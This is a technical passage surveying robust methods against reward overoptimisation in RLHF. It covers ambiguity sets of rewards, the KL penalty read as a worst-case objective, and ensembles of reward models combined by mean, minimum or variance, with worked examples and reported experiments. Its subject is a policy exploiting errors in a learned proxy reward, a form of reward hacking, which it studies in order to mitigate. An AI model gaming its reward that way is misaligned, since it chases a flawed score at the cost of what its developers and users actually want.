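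- The ambiguity set contains the true reward. If it doesn't, the overrating of the chosen policy comes back into the bound. For the linear case, Zhu and colleagues prove that containment holds with high probability. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same for more general classes of reward, using sets built from the likelihood of the data. Both proofs assume that the true reward belongs to the class of models under consideration.
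- Training finds the policy with the highest worst-case value. If the policy it finds falls short by some amount, the bound grows by the same amount. The ellipsoid formula makes the worst case easy to compute for linear rewards, but Zhu and colleagues note that their method may not carry over directly to a neural network.
- The comparator is among the policies that training could have chosen.
- Prompts in use follow the same distribution as the prompts in the calculation.

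The statistical results add some more:

- Verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model with a single true reward, and are independent of one another. Systematic bias among annotators violates this, and more comparisons from the same annotators will not reveal the violation.
- In the linear case, the features are fixed and rich enough to express the true reward. In practice, developers usually train the features along with the weights.
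- The chi-squared bound requires that the data give some probability to every response that the policy might produce. To compute the bound, one must also know that probability. Barla and colleagues point out that developers often don't. In the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, for instance, the responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose response probabilities are not available to outsiders.

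## Errors chosen state by state or all together

The guarantee in the previous section holds for an ambiguity set of any shape, if the true reward lies inside it. The shape still matters because it determines which errors can occur together. Two sets can allow the same range of error at every state but give a policy very different worst-case values, if only one of them allows all the errors to reach their limits at once.

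### Three shapes of ambiguity set

In a general MDP, a reward function is a table with one entry for each pair of state $s$ and action $a$. An (s,a)-rectangular set gives every entry its own range and leaves the entries unconnected:

$$\mathcal R=\{r:\ r(s,a)\in\mathcal R_{s,a}\ \text{for every } s\text{ and }a\}.$$

The range $\mathcal R_{s,a}$ is usually the interval from $\hat r(s,a)-\alpha(s,a)$ to $\hat r(s,a)+\alpha(s,a)$, so the whole set is a box around the proxy. An s-rectangular set requires only that $r(s,\cdot)\in\mathcal R_s$ for every $s$. It may therefore limit the combined error across actions in one state, but the errors in each state are still chosen separately. A coupled set links errors at different states, for example by limiting the combined error over the whole table.

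For a language model, an (s,a)-rectangular set has a separate range for each response to each prompt, and an s-rectangular set has a separate budget for each prompt. A set is coupled if one budget covers all prompts, or if the rewards depend on common parameters. Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid is coupled in the second way, because changing the weight of one feature changes the reward of every response that has it. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, point out that sets estimated from data tend to be coupled. For example, a confidence region around a maximum likelihood estimate constrains all the unknowns through a single inequality.

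If each token is an action with its own range of error, the errors add up over the response. A half-width of 0.05 per token allows a total error of 10 on a 200-token response, so longer responses look worse simply because they are longer. This doesn't happen when each action is a whole response with a single range of error.

### Why separate errors permit recursion

The standard way to solve an MDP is Bellman recursion, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. The robust version adds a minimum at each state:

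$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{r_s\in\mathcal R_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r_s(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$, and the minimum covers only the rewards at $s$. In a rectangular set, the worst rewards from each state combine into a reward function that is also in the set. Minimising state by state therefore gives the true worst case. In a coupled set, the combined function may exceed the common budget.

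Gadot and colleagues prove that, in that case, the recursion finds the worst case over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the coupled one, which we can call its rectangular hull. At any single state, the coupled set and its hull contain the same possible rewards, so a calculation that handles one state at a time gives the same result for both. The recursion converges as usual, and nothing in its output shows that the answer is for a larger set than the modeller specified. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, for uncertain transitions, the two rectangular shapes are essentially the only ones that permit a general recursion of this kind.

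Without recursion, uncertain transitions can be very hard to handle. The hardness proof by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem starts from integer programs, optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof turns each constraint of the integer program into a linear constraint on the transition probabilities. An efficient method for all coupled sets would therefore solve all integer programs efficiently. The proof doesn't cover sets with one simple limit on the total error, and Kumar and colleagues argue that such sets may be tractable even when the transitions are uncertain.

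Coupled rewards are much easier to handle, because the return is linear in the reward when the transitions are known. For a fixed policy, the worst reward function minimises the sum of rewards weighted by the known occupancy measure. This problem is convex for any convex set of rewards and can be solved without recursion.

### One budget for the whole table

Gadot and colleagues work out the coupled case for sets that limit the total error. Their ambiguity set contains every reward function within a radius $\alpha$ of the proxy, and a number $p\ge 1$ determines how the errors add up:

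$$\mathcal R_p=\Big\{r:\ \Big(\sum_{s,a}|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

Let $q$ satisfy $1/p+1/q=1$, and write $\|d^\pi\|_q=\big(\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)^q\big)^{1/q}$ for the size of the occupancy measure. By Hölder's inequality, no error in the set can lower the average reward by more than $\alpha\|d^\pi\|_q$, and for $p>1$ the following reward function lowers it by exactly that amount:

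$$r_{\text{worst}}(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\|d^\pi\|_q}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

The worst case thus takes most from the state-action pairs that the policy visits most. The penalty $\alpha\|d^\pi\|_q$ is small for a policy that spreads its time evenly and large for one that stays in one place. Gadot and colleagues compare the penalties that the three shapes produce:

| Shape of the set | Loss of average reward in the worst case |
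|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular, half-width $\alpha(s,a)$ | $\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\alpha(s,a)$ |
| s-rectangular, radius $\alpha_s$ at each state | $\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\alpha_s\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_q$ |
| Coupled, one radius $\alpha$ | $\alpha\,\|d^\pi\|_q$ |

Suppose there are 100 states with one action each, a policy visits them all equally often, and the errors may add up to at most 1 in total ($p=1$). A worst-case reward function puts the whole error on one state, where the policy spends 1% of its time, so the policy loses 0.01. In the rectangular hull, each state may have an error of 1 regardless of the others, and the policy loses 1. A modeller who set a total budget but solved the problem by Bellman recursion would therefore overstate the worst-case loss a hundredfold. If the budget limits the sum of squared errors instead ($p=2$), the worst case is an error of 0.1 in every state, and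 the policy loses 0.1. The rectangular hull is the same as before, so the loss under it is still 1.

Kumar and colleagues measure the same excess by volume. A ball fills 0.25% of the cube around it in 10 dimensions, and a fraction of about $10^{-70}$ in 100 dimensions. Most of the cube lies near its corners, where every error is large at once. But volume exaggerates the practical difference, because the worst-case value depends only on how far the set extends in the direction of the policy's occupancy measure. In the example with squared errors, that distance differs between the two sets by a factor of 10.

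A coupled set can be more cautious than a box, because its budget must be large enough to contain the actual errors. Suppose the proxy is off by 0.1 in each of the 100 states. A box needs a half-width of 0.1 to contain this error, a budget on squared errors needs a radius of 1, and a budget on the plain sum needs a radius of 10. For the policy that visits all states equally, the worst-case loss is 0.1 under all three. For a policy that stays in one state, it is 0.1 under the box, 1 under the squared budget and 10 under the plain sum. A budget on the total suits a proxy with a few large errors in unknown places much better than one that overrates some feature, such as length, wherever it appears.

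Gadot and colleagues tested the two shapes on random problems with 5 to 15 states and 5 actions. They trained one policy against a coupled set and another against an s-rectangular set with the same radius at every state. They then drew 1,000 reward functions that neither policy had seen from a normal distribution with correlated errors, and averaged each policy's worst 5% of results. The policy trained against the coupled set had the better average over a range of radii, and its results depended less on the choice of radius. The test somewhat favours the coupled set, because correlated normal errors spread out in a shape closer to a ball than a box.

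Gadot and colleagues also adapted the method to two simulated control tasks, a car that must climb a hill and a four-legged robot. Neither task involved a learned reward. Each had a region that penalised the agent, and the researchers changed the region's extent after training. When the change was large, the robust policies earned more reward than policies from a standard algorithm or policies trained on many versions of the reward. They also earned more than the standard algorithm's policies under the unchanged reward, which the researchers attribute to a known side benefit of regularisation. Some of the advantage in the altered tasks may have the same cause.

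For a language model, an unweighted budget would be a poor choice. With $p=2$, the penalty is smallest when all responses are equally likely, and most possible strings of text are gibberish. Gadot and colleagues also allow a weight for each error. If the weights are the probabilities $\mu$ of the responses in the data, the set contains every reward within mean squared distance $\alpha^2$ of the proxy, and the penalty becomes

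$$\alpha\sqrt{\sum_{x,y}\frac{d^\pi(x,y)^2}{\mu(x,y)}}=\alpha\sqrt{1+\chi^2(d^\pi\|\mu)}.$$

This is the chi-squared penalty of the previous section, which therefore corresponds to a coupled set with a single budget shared by all prompts and responses. Lowering the reward of a prompt-response pair with zero weight takes up none of the budget, so that reward can fall without limit. Any policy that uses the pair then has a worst-case value of minus infinity.

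### A box of equal width gives no protection

The simplest ambiguity set gives every response the same margin of error. In a box, the worst reward function takes the lower end of every interval. As Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, show, solving the robust problem then amounts to subtracting $\alpha(s,a)$ from each reward and proceeding as usual. If the half-width is the same number $\alpha$ everywhere, the loss is

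$$\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\alpha=\alpha$$

for every policy, because the shares in the occupancy measure add up to one. The policies keep their order, and the worst-case policy is the ordinary policy, overoptimisation included.

In the earlier case, the proxy gives response A a reward of 0.70 and response B 0.80. If both intervals have a half-width of 0.4, the worst-case rewards are 0.30 and 0.40, so B still scores higher, as it would with any other common half-width. The worst-case policy chose A earlier only because A's interval was narrow (0.05 on each side) and B's was wide (0.40).

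The equal-width box assumes that the reward model is accurate to within $\alpha$ on every response. If that were true, the ordinary policy would lose at most $2\alpha$ against any other, and the worst-case policy would have no better guarantee. But the comparison data do not support a uniform bound, since they contain many examples of some responses and none of others. The width has to be larger where the data are thin. For averages of independent measurements, it would be proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of measurements.

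Measuring rewards from the reference policy, as the previous section recommends, does little to fix the box's problems. The worst case can then also raise the rewards of responses that the new policy gives less often, and the loss becomes $\alpha\sum_y|\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)|$ for each prompt. Moving probability from one response to another raises the worst-case value only if their proxy rewards differ by more than $2\alpha$. The loss is the same whether the new response is common or rare, so any probability that moves goes to the response with the highest proxy reward. In the example with proxy rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, where the proxy overrates the rare third response, a policy trained with a half-width of 0.1 moves the second response's entire 49% probability to the third. With a half-width above 0.14, the policy doesn't change at all.

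### Penalties as worst cases in disguise

In all these cases, the worst case over a set of rewards equals the proxy value minus a penalty on the policy. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove this for rectangular reward sets in general. The penalty at each state is the largest loss that the permitted errors at that state can cause:

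$$\Omega_s(\pi)=\max_{e\in\mathcal E_s}\ \Big(-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e(a)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal E_s$ is the set of possible errors there. Adding such a penalty to an objective is what the field calls regularisation.

The equivalence saves a lot of computing. On a grid of 25 squares with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman and colleagues needed 54.8 seconds to evaluate one policy by solving the minimisation at every step. Using the penalty gave the same value in 0.02 seconds, while an ordinary evaluation took 0.008 seconds. Ho and colleagues object that the transition sets in this method include "probabilities" that may be negative or not add up to one. This objection doesn't apply to uncertain rewards, since a reward can be any number.

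With an (s,a)-rectangular set, at least one best policy always picks a single action in each state. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that, with a separate error budget for each state, the best policy mixes the actions whose values are above a threshold and never uses the rest. Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the squared errors can sum to at most 0.25. The threshold is then 0.4. The first two responses exceed it by 0.4 and 0.3, and the policy chooses them in that proportion, with probabilities of about 57% and 43%. A KL penalty, by contrast, leaves some probability on every response that the reference policy might give.

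### The errors that a KL penalty covers

One can also start from a penalty and look for its set of rewards. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka did this for a broad class of penalties in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021). For the KL penalty, Derman and colleagues give a set in which the error allowed on each action depends on how likely the policy is to take it. The set changes with the policy, so it cannot express a fixed belief about the true reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive a set that stays the same for all policies. In the notation used here, with $\tau$ as the strength of the penalty, it is

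$$\mathcal R_\tau=\Big\{r:\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)}{\tau}\Big)\Big]\le 1\ \text{ for every prompt }x\Big\}.$$

The derivation is short. Fix a prompt and let $\Delta(y)=\hat r(y)-r(y)$ be the amount by which the proxy overrates a response. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tau\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\tau}}{\pi(y)}\Big]\le\tau\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\tau}\big],$$

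because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. For a reward in the set, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the proxy overrates the policy by no more than the KL penalty. The choice $\Delta(y)=\tau\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ belongs to the set and reaches this limit. Therefore

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R_\tau}\mathbb E_\pi[r]=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

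The usual RLHF objective is thus already a worst-case objective. Its ambiguity set is s-rectangular because the condition on the rewards applies to each prompt separately, and the set grows with $\tau$. At the best policy, the worst case lowers the rewards of the favoured responses and raises those of the others until all are equal, so changing the policy further would not increase its expected reward under those rewards.

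What the set leaves out is large errors on rare responses. Consider a kind of response that has a total probability of $p$ under the reference policy, and suppose the proxy overrates all such responses by $\Delta$. These responses alone contribute $p\,e^{\Delta/\tau}$ to the average, which must not exceed 1, so

$$\Delta\le\tau\log(1/p).$$

A root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on data from the reference policy permits, as noted earlier, an error of up to $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$ on the same responses. With $\tau=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two limits compare as follows:

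| Reference probability $p$ | Largest overrating in the KL set | Largest overrating that the training error permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.92 | 10 |
| 0.00000001 | 1.84 | 1,000 |

Real reward models don't produce errors of 1,000, but they could conceivably be wrong by several units on an unfamiliar kind of response. The relevant probability is that of the whole kind, such as all responses above a certain length. Any single long response is so improbable that the KL set allows a large error on it, but the set doesn't allow such an error on all long responses together.

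The example in the previous section was a response with a reference probability of 0.0001 and an error of 10. If a policy always gives that response, the KL penalty at $\tau=0.1$ is 0.92, which leaves 9.08 of the overrating uncovered. Covering all of it would require $\tau\approx1.1$. That stronger penalty would also apply to familiar responses. If one response were rated one unit above another, its odds relative to the other would be only 2.5 times what they were under the reference policy.

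Membership in the KL set also depends on reward levels. A proxy that overrates everything by the same constant falls outside the set, although this error is harmless. If we align the levels so that the proxy and the true reward have the same average under the reference policy, any remaining error falls outside the set, and the right-hand side of the inequality above measures by how much. This shortfall may be small, or it may exceed the guaranteed improvement. In the three-response example from the first section, the penalised objective at $\tau=0.02$ ends about 0.11 above its value for the reference policy. True quality would have to rise by at least that much if the aligned true reward were in the set, but it falls by 0.27.

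### One minimum per response or one for the whole policy

Suppose now that the ambiguity set is a list of reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$, such as an ensemble trained on the same comparisons. There are two natural ways to take the worst case:

$$\text{per response: }\ \max_\pi\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[\min_i r_i(x,y)\big],\qquad\text{whole policy: }\ \max_\pi\,\min_i\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[r_i(x,y)\big].$$

The per-response version may use a different model for each response, which gives the worst case over the (s,a)-rectangular hull of the list. Its value is never higher than that of the whole-policy version, which uses one model throughout. The two can favour different policies, as this example with one prompt and two models shows:

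| Response | First model | Second model | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the minimum over the reward models is taken separately for each response, the best policy always gives C and has a worst-case value of 0.5. If it is taken once for the whole policy, the best policy gives A and B half the time each and has a value of 0.6 under either model. The mixture earns that 0.6 if one of the models is right about everything, although half of its responses are bad. If each model is wrong about one response and A and B are both worth 0.2, the mixture earns only 0.2, while C still earns 0.5.

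The choice therefore depends on how one expects the models to fail. The per-response minimum is a lower bound on a policy's true value if, for each response, at least one model does not overrate it. By the containment argument, the same guarantee for the whole-policy minimum requires one model, or some fixed weighted average of the models, to be right about all responses, which is a demanding condition for a short list of models.

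*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) compared the two versions in a small navigation task. A designer writes a reward function for a robot on a map of dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later meets lava, which the designer never considered. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one and samples reward functions that fit the behaviour the written reward produces on the original map. These functions assign different rewards to lava. The robot then plans the route with the best worst-case score, calculated either with the one sampled function that scores the whole route lowest or by taking the lowest sampled reward separately at each step.

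Taking the minimum at each step is more conservative in principle, and it was also substantially more robust in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the number of samples was small. The per-step minimum accounts for every doubtful terrain if each one, including lava, is rated low by at least one sample, whereas a single minimum for the route needs one sample that rates them all low. Suppose there are five doubtful terrains and five samples, and each sample independently rates each terrain low with probability one half. The chance that every terrain is rated low by at least one sample is then 85%, while the chance that a single sample rates them all low is 15%. If this explanation is right, the coupled version did worse because the list of samples was a poor approximation of the intended set, so the result is only weak evidence against coupled sets that contain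 all the plausible rewards.

The tests also confirmed that the planner needs a baseline. Without one, if an action has a reward of zero under every sampled reward function, a worst-case planner chooses it unless the alternative is better under all of them. Which action has the zero depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Of the three baselines the researchers tried, the average behaviour on the training map worked best. They add that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, so it will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava.

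For language models, the per-response minimum has the practical advantage of giving each response a single score, which an existing training program can use like any other reward. The whole-policy minimum requires an estimate of each reward model's average score over many prompts, and the reward model with the lowest average may change as the policy changes. Neither minimum helps when every reward model on the list scores a response too highly.

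## Sets made from several reward models

The simplest way to build an ambiguity set is to train the reward model several times and treat each copy as a possible true reward. Copies that differ in some random detail of training should agree on responses like those in the comparison data and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The spread between their scores serves as a margin of error, so the set widens where the data are sparse without anyone having to measure how sparse they are. This works only to the extent that the copies disagree more where their scores are less accurate.

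### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ that $k$ models give a response into a single reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\bar r=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k r_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The mean is not a cautious rule. If four of five models score a response correctly and the fifth overrates it by 5 units, the mean overrates it by 1, and training can exploit that error. The minimum gives the correct score in this case. It is the per-response minimum from the previous section, which is safe if at least one model doesn't overrate the response. The variance rule penalises disagreement between the models at a rate $\lambda$ that the developer has to choose.

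The minimum and the variance rule require the models' scores to share a common level on each prompt, which comparisons don't supply. The mean doesn't, because adding a constant to one model's scores shifts the mean equally for every response. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, scored one dataset with five reward models built on different language models, and the average scores ranged from −1.0 to 6.7. Without adjustment, the model that averages 6.7 would rarely supply the minimum, so it would have little effect on it. They rescale each model's scores by its own mean and standard deviation, which aligns the models overall but not on each prompt.

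Taking the lowest score also helps only if the spread of scores differs between responses. If five reward models have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$, the lowest score is on average $1.16s$ below the mean. If $s$ is the same for every response, all responses lose the same amount on average and the ranking changes only by chance, as with the box of equal width.

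### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using openly available models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The comparisons covered 46,000 prompts. Since human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped. Each ensemble had five models trained on the same data, differing only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples.

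Under best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. Coste and colleagues report that, compared with the average single model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% without label noise and by about 75% with it (the abstract gives 70%). These percentages depend on the gold scale's arbitrary zero point. Win rates don't, and they show a more modest gain. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles beat the single models on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule combined the scores. In this setting, nearly all of the benefit came from using five models rather than from combining their scores cautiously.

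Caution mattered more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, the policy trained on the mean won 50.8% of the time against single-model policies, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance rule. With the largest proxies, the policy trained on the mean won 56.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the variance rule. These figures vary by about three points depending on which single model is the opponent. The difference may arise because a policy trained on the mean moves towards responses on which the models disagree. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy maximised their mean, but by only about 20% under the variance rule.

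In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, but not by themselves. The combination caused no noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced the gold reward considerably. Adding a fourth model to a set of three helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little. A developer could not have found a safe single model by checking validation loss, because the model with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

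*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reduced the computation needed by using one reward model with three output layers, or heads, on a shared body. Its policies reached gold scores similar to those from three separate models, although the shared model needed only one pass through the data and each separate model needed three. However, heads on a shared body may be more likely to make the same mistakes.

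### One formula behind the three rules

The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one worst-case problem. Let $p$ be the distribution of possible rewards for a given response, for example equal weight on each of the five scores. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, but pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$. The reward in the worst case is

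$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|p)\big\}.$$

To solve the problem, define $Z=\mathbb E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and the tilted distribution $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Substituting $Q^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|p)=\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|Q^*)-\beta\log Z.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $Q=Q^*$. Therefore

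$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Economists and statisticians know this quantity as the entropic risk measure. If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary cannot afford to move away from $p$, and $\tilde r$ becomes the mean. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the adversary puts all its weight on the lowest score, and $\tilde r$ becomes the minimum. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

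$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\dots,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p$, and $\kappa_3$ measures its skewness. For a normal distribution, everything after the variance term is zero, and what remains is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. The choice of rule is thus an assumption about the shape of the uncertainty and about how far the adversary can go.

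The caution comes from the adversary rather than from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also treat the uncertain reward as a Bayesian inference problem with no adversary. The resulting reward is $\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is higher than the mean reward for an uncertain response.

### A worked example with five models

Suppose that five models give response A scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. Response B gets 2 from four of them and 0 from the fifth. The mean is 1.0 for A and 1.6 for B, and the minimum is 0.9 for A and 0 for B. The variances, with a divisor of five as in the rule above, are 0.004 and 0.64. (Hahami and colleagues divide by four, which would make the penalties a quarter larger.)

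| $\beta$ | $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ | A, either rule | B, entropic formula | B, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

Both rules still rank B above A at $\beta=1$, but the order reverses at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.5$, the adversary raises the weight on the dissenting model from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average score to 0.14. Adding the penalty of 0.63 for changing the weights gives 0.77.

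At $\beta=0.1$, the variance rule gives B a reward of −1.60, although no model scored it below zero. The entropic formula never gives a reward below the lowest score, because it adds a nonnegative penalty to a weighted average of the scores. The variance rule drops the terms after the variance, which are large when the scores are skewed and $\beta$ is small. It also penalises unusually high scores as much as unusually low ones. If all five models score a response 0, its combined reward is 0. If one score rises to 2, the variance rule with $\lambda=1$ lowers the reward to −0.24, while the entropic formula raises it to 0.11. Under the variance rule, once a model's score is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean, raising it further lowers the reward.

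Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, since skewness is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Variance is hard to estimate too. For normally distributed scores from $k$ models, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is 71% for five models. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 models. With five, the estimate is less than half the true variance for 26% of responses, and less than a tenth for about 2%. Training will tend to favour such responses, because they look more certain than they are.

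The value of $\lambda$ is another difficulty. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, which leaves nothing to tune. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, a KL penalty of 0.01 would then require $\lambda=50$, but they got their good results with $\lambda=0.5$. At $\lambda=50$, scores with a standard deviation of just 0.3 would be penalised by 4.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may make up for an ensemble whose spread doesn't match its real uncertainty. If so, the formula explains why the penalty has the form it does, but doesn't explain its size.

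Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked, but some methods are more sensitive to the penalty's weight. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a single model to output a distribution of rewards and subtracts a multiple of its uncertainty. With a weight of 0, training behaved much as it did with an ordinary reward model. A weight of 10 gave the best results, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

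### Mixing the worst case with a best guess

Yan and colleagues argue that a pure worst case is too conservative, and that it depends heavily on how well the set represents the uncertainty. They therefore combine it with an ordinary objective. With $\hat r$ as the best-guess reward and $w$ as the weight on it, the policy maximises

$$w\,R(\pi,\hat r)+(1-w)\min_{i}R(\pi,r_i),$$

minus the usual KL penalty. The formula takes one minimum for the whole policy, although their analysis describes taking the lowest score for each response.

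The rewards come from a model with five heads, called a Bayesian reward model ensemble. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the score is a random draw from the normal distribution they define. An ordinary reward model is first trained on all the comparisons. Each head is then trained on a fifth of the data to match a target calculated from the first model's predicted probability that one response beats the other. The best-guess reward for a response is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation.

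In this construction, a small standard deviation does not show that a head's score is correct. For a head with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected squared error against a target $t$ is $(m-t)^2+s^2$. Training therefore pushes $s$ towards zero wherever there are data, whether or not the target is right. A small $s$ is still a useful sign that the head was trained on similar responses. All five heads are also trained on the first model's predictions, so they may inherit its errors.

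Yan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for 800 steps with $w$ between 0 (the pure worst case) and 1 (the ordinary objective), and tested the results on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. They report gains over the ordinary objective of 2.42% at $w=0.4$ and 2.03% at $w=0.6$. These are averages of relative changes, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contributes about 40% of the larger figure. In percentage points of accuracy, their results for the 15 benchmarks that measure it give the following averages:

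| Weight $w$ on the best guess | Average gain over $w=1$ | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 points | 35.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.00 points | 35.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.06 points | 36.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.89 points | 36.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.62 points | 33.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.5% |

Before this training, the model's accuracy on GSM8K was 33.2%, so training on the ordinary objective lowered it. Including the worst case helped, but the results barely support the claim that the mixture beats the pure worst case, since every weight from 0 to 0.4 gives about the same average. Benchmark accuracy is also an indirect measure of overoptimisation, because it can reveal lost skills but not whether the policy exploits errors in its reward.

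In a related test, Yan and colleagues trained one policy on the lowest of the five scores and another on the highest. The policy trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, the other did better on three, and they tied on one. They suggest that missing a good response does little harm because a prompt usually has several, while pursuing a bad one can misdirect training.

They also argue that when a reward model is so far from its training data that its scores are random, taking the lowest of several scores should do less harm than using a single score. If every response gets the same reward, none is better than average, so the reward gives training no direction and the policy stays near its starting point. The lowest of several random scores varies less than a single score, so it is closer to a constant reward. An experiment with purely random rewards supported this.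 After 200 steps, performance had fallen least with constant rewards, more with the minimum, and most with single random scores.

The argument supports combining scores, but it doesn't favour the minimum. For five independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum has a standard deviation of 0.67 and the mean 0.45, so by this reasoning the mean would be the safer choice. A direct comparison using the trained heads is better evidence for the minimum. The policy trained on the mean did worse than the one trained on the minimum, and its performance tended to decline late in training.

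### Combining policies instead of rewards

Barla and colleagues apply the same idea without an explicit reward model. Their method, PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}$, also works in reverse, so any policy $\pi_\ell$ implies a reward:

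$$r_\ell(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_\ell(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one policy on each, with a slightly modified DPO objective that makes the implied reward differences smaller. It then takes the lowest implied reward for each response. Putting this minimum back into the exact solution cancels the reference policy. Apart from corrections such as one for the constants, the result is

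$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\propto\min_{\ell}\pi_\ell(y\mid x).$$

A response is likely under the combined policy only if every individual policy gives it a reasonable probability. Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The minima are 20%, 30% and 10%, which add up to 60%. Dividing each by this total gives the combined policy's probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%. The second response is now the most likely, although it wasn't the most likely under either policy.

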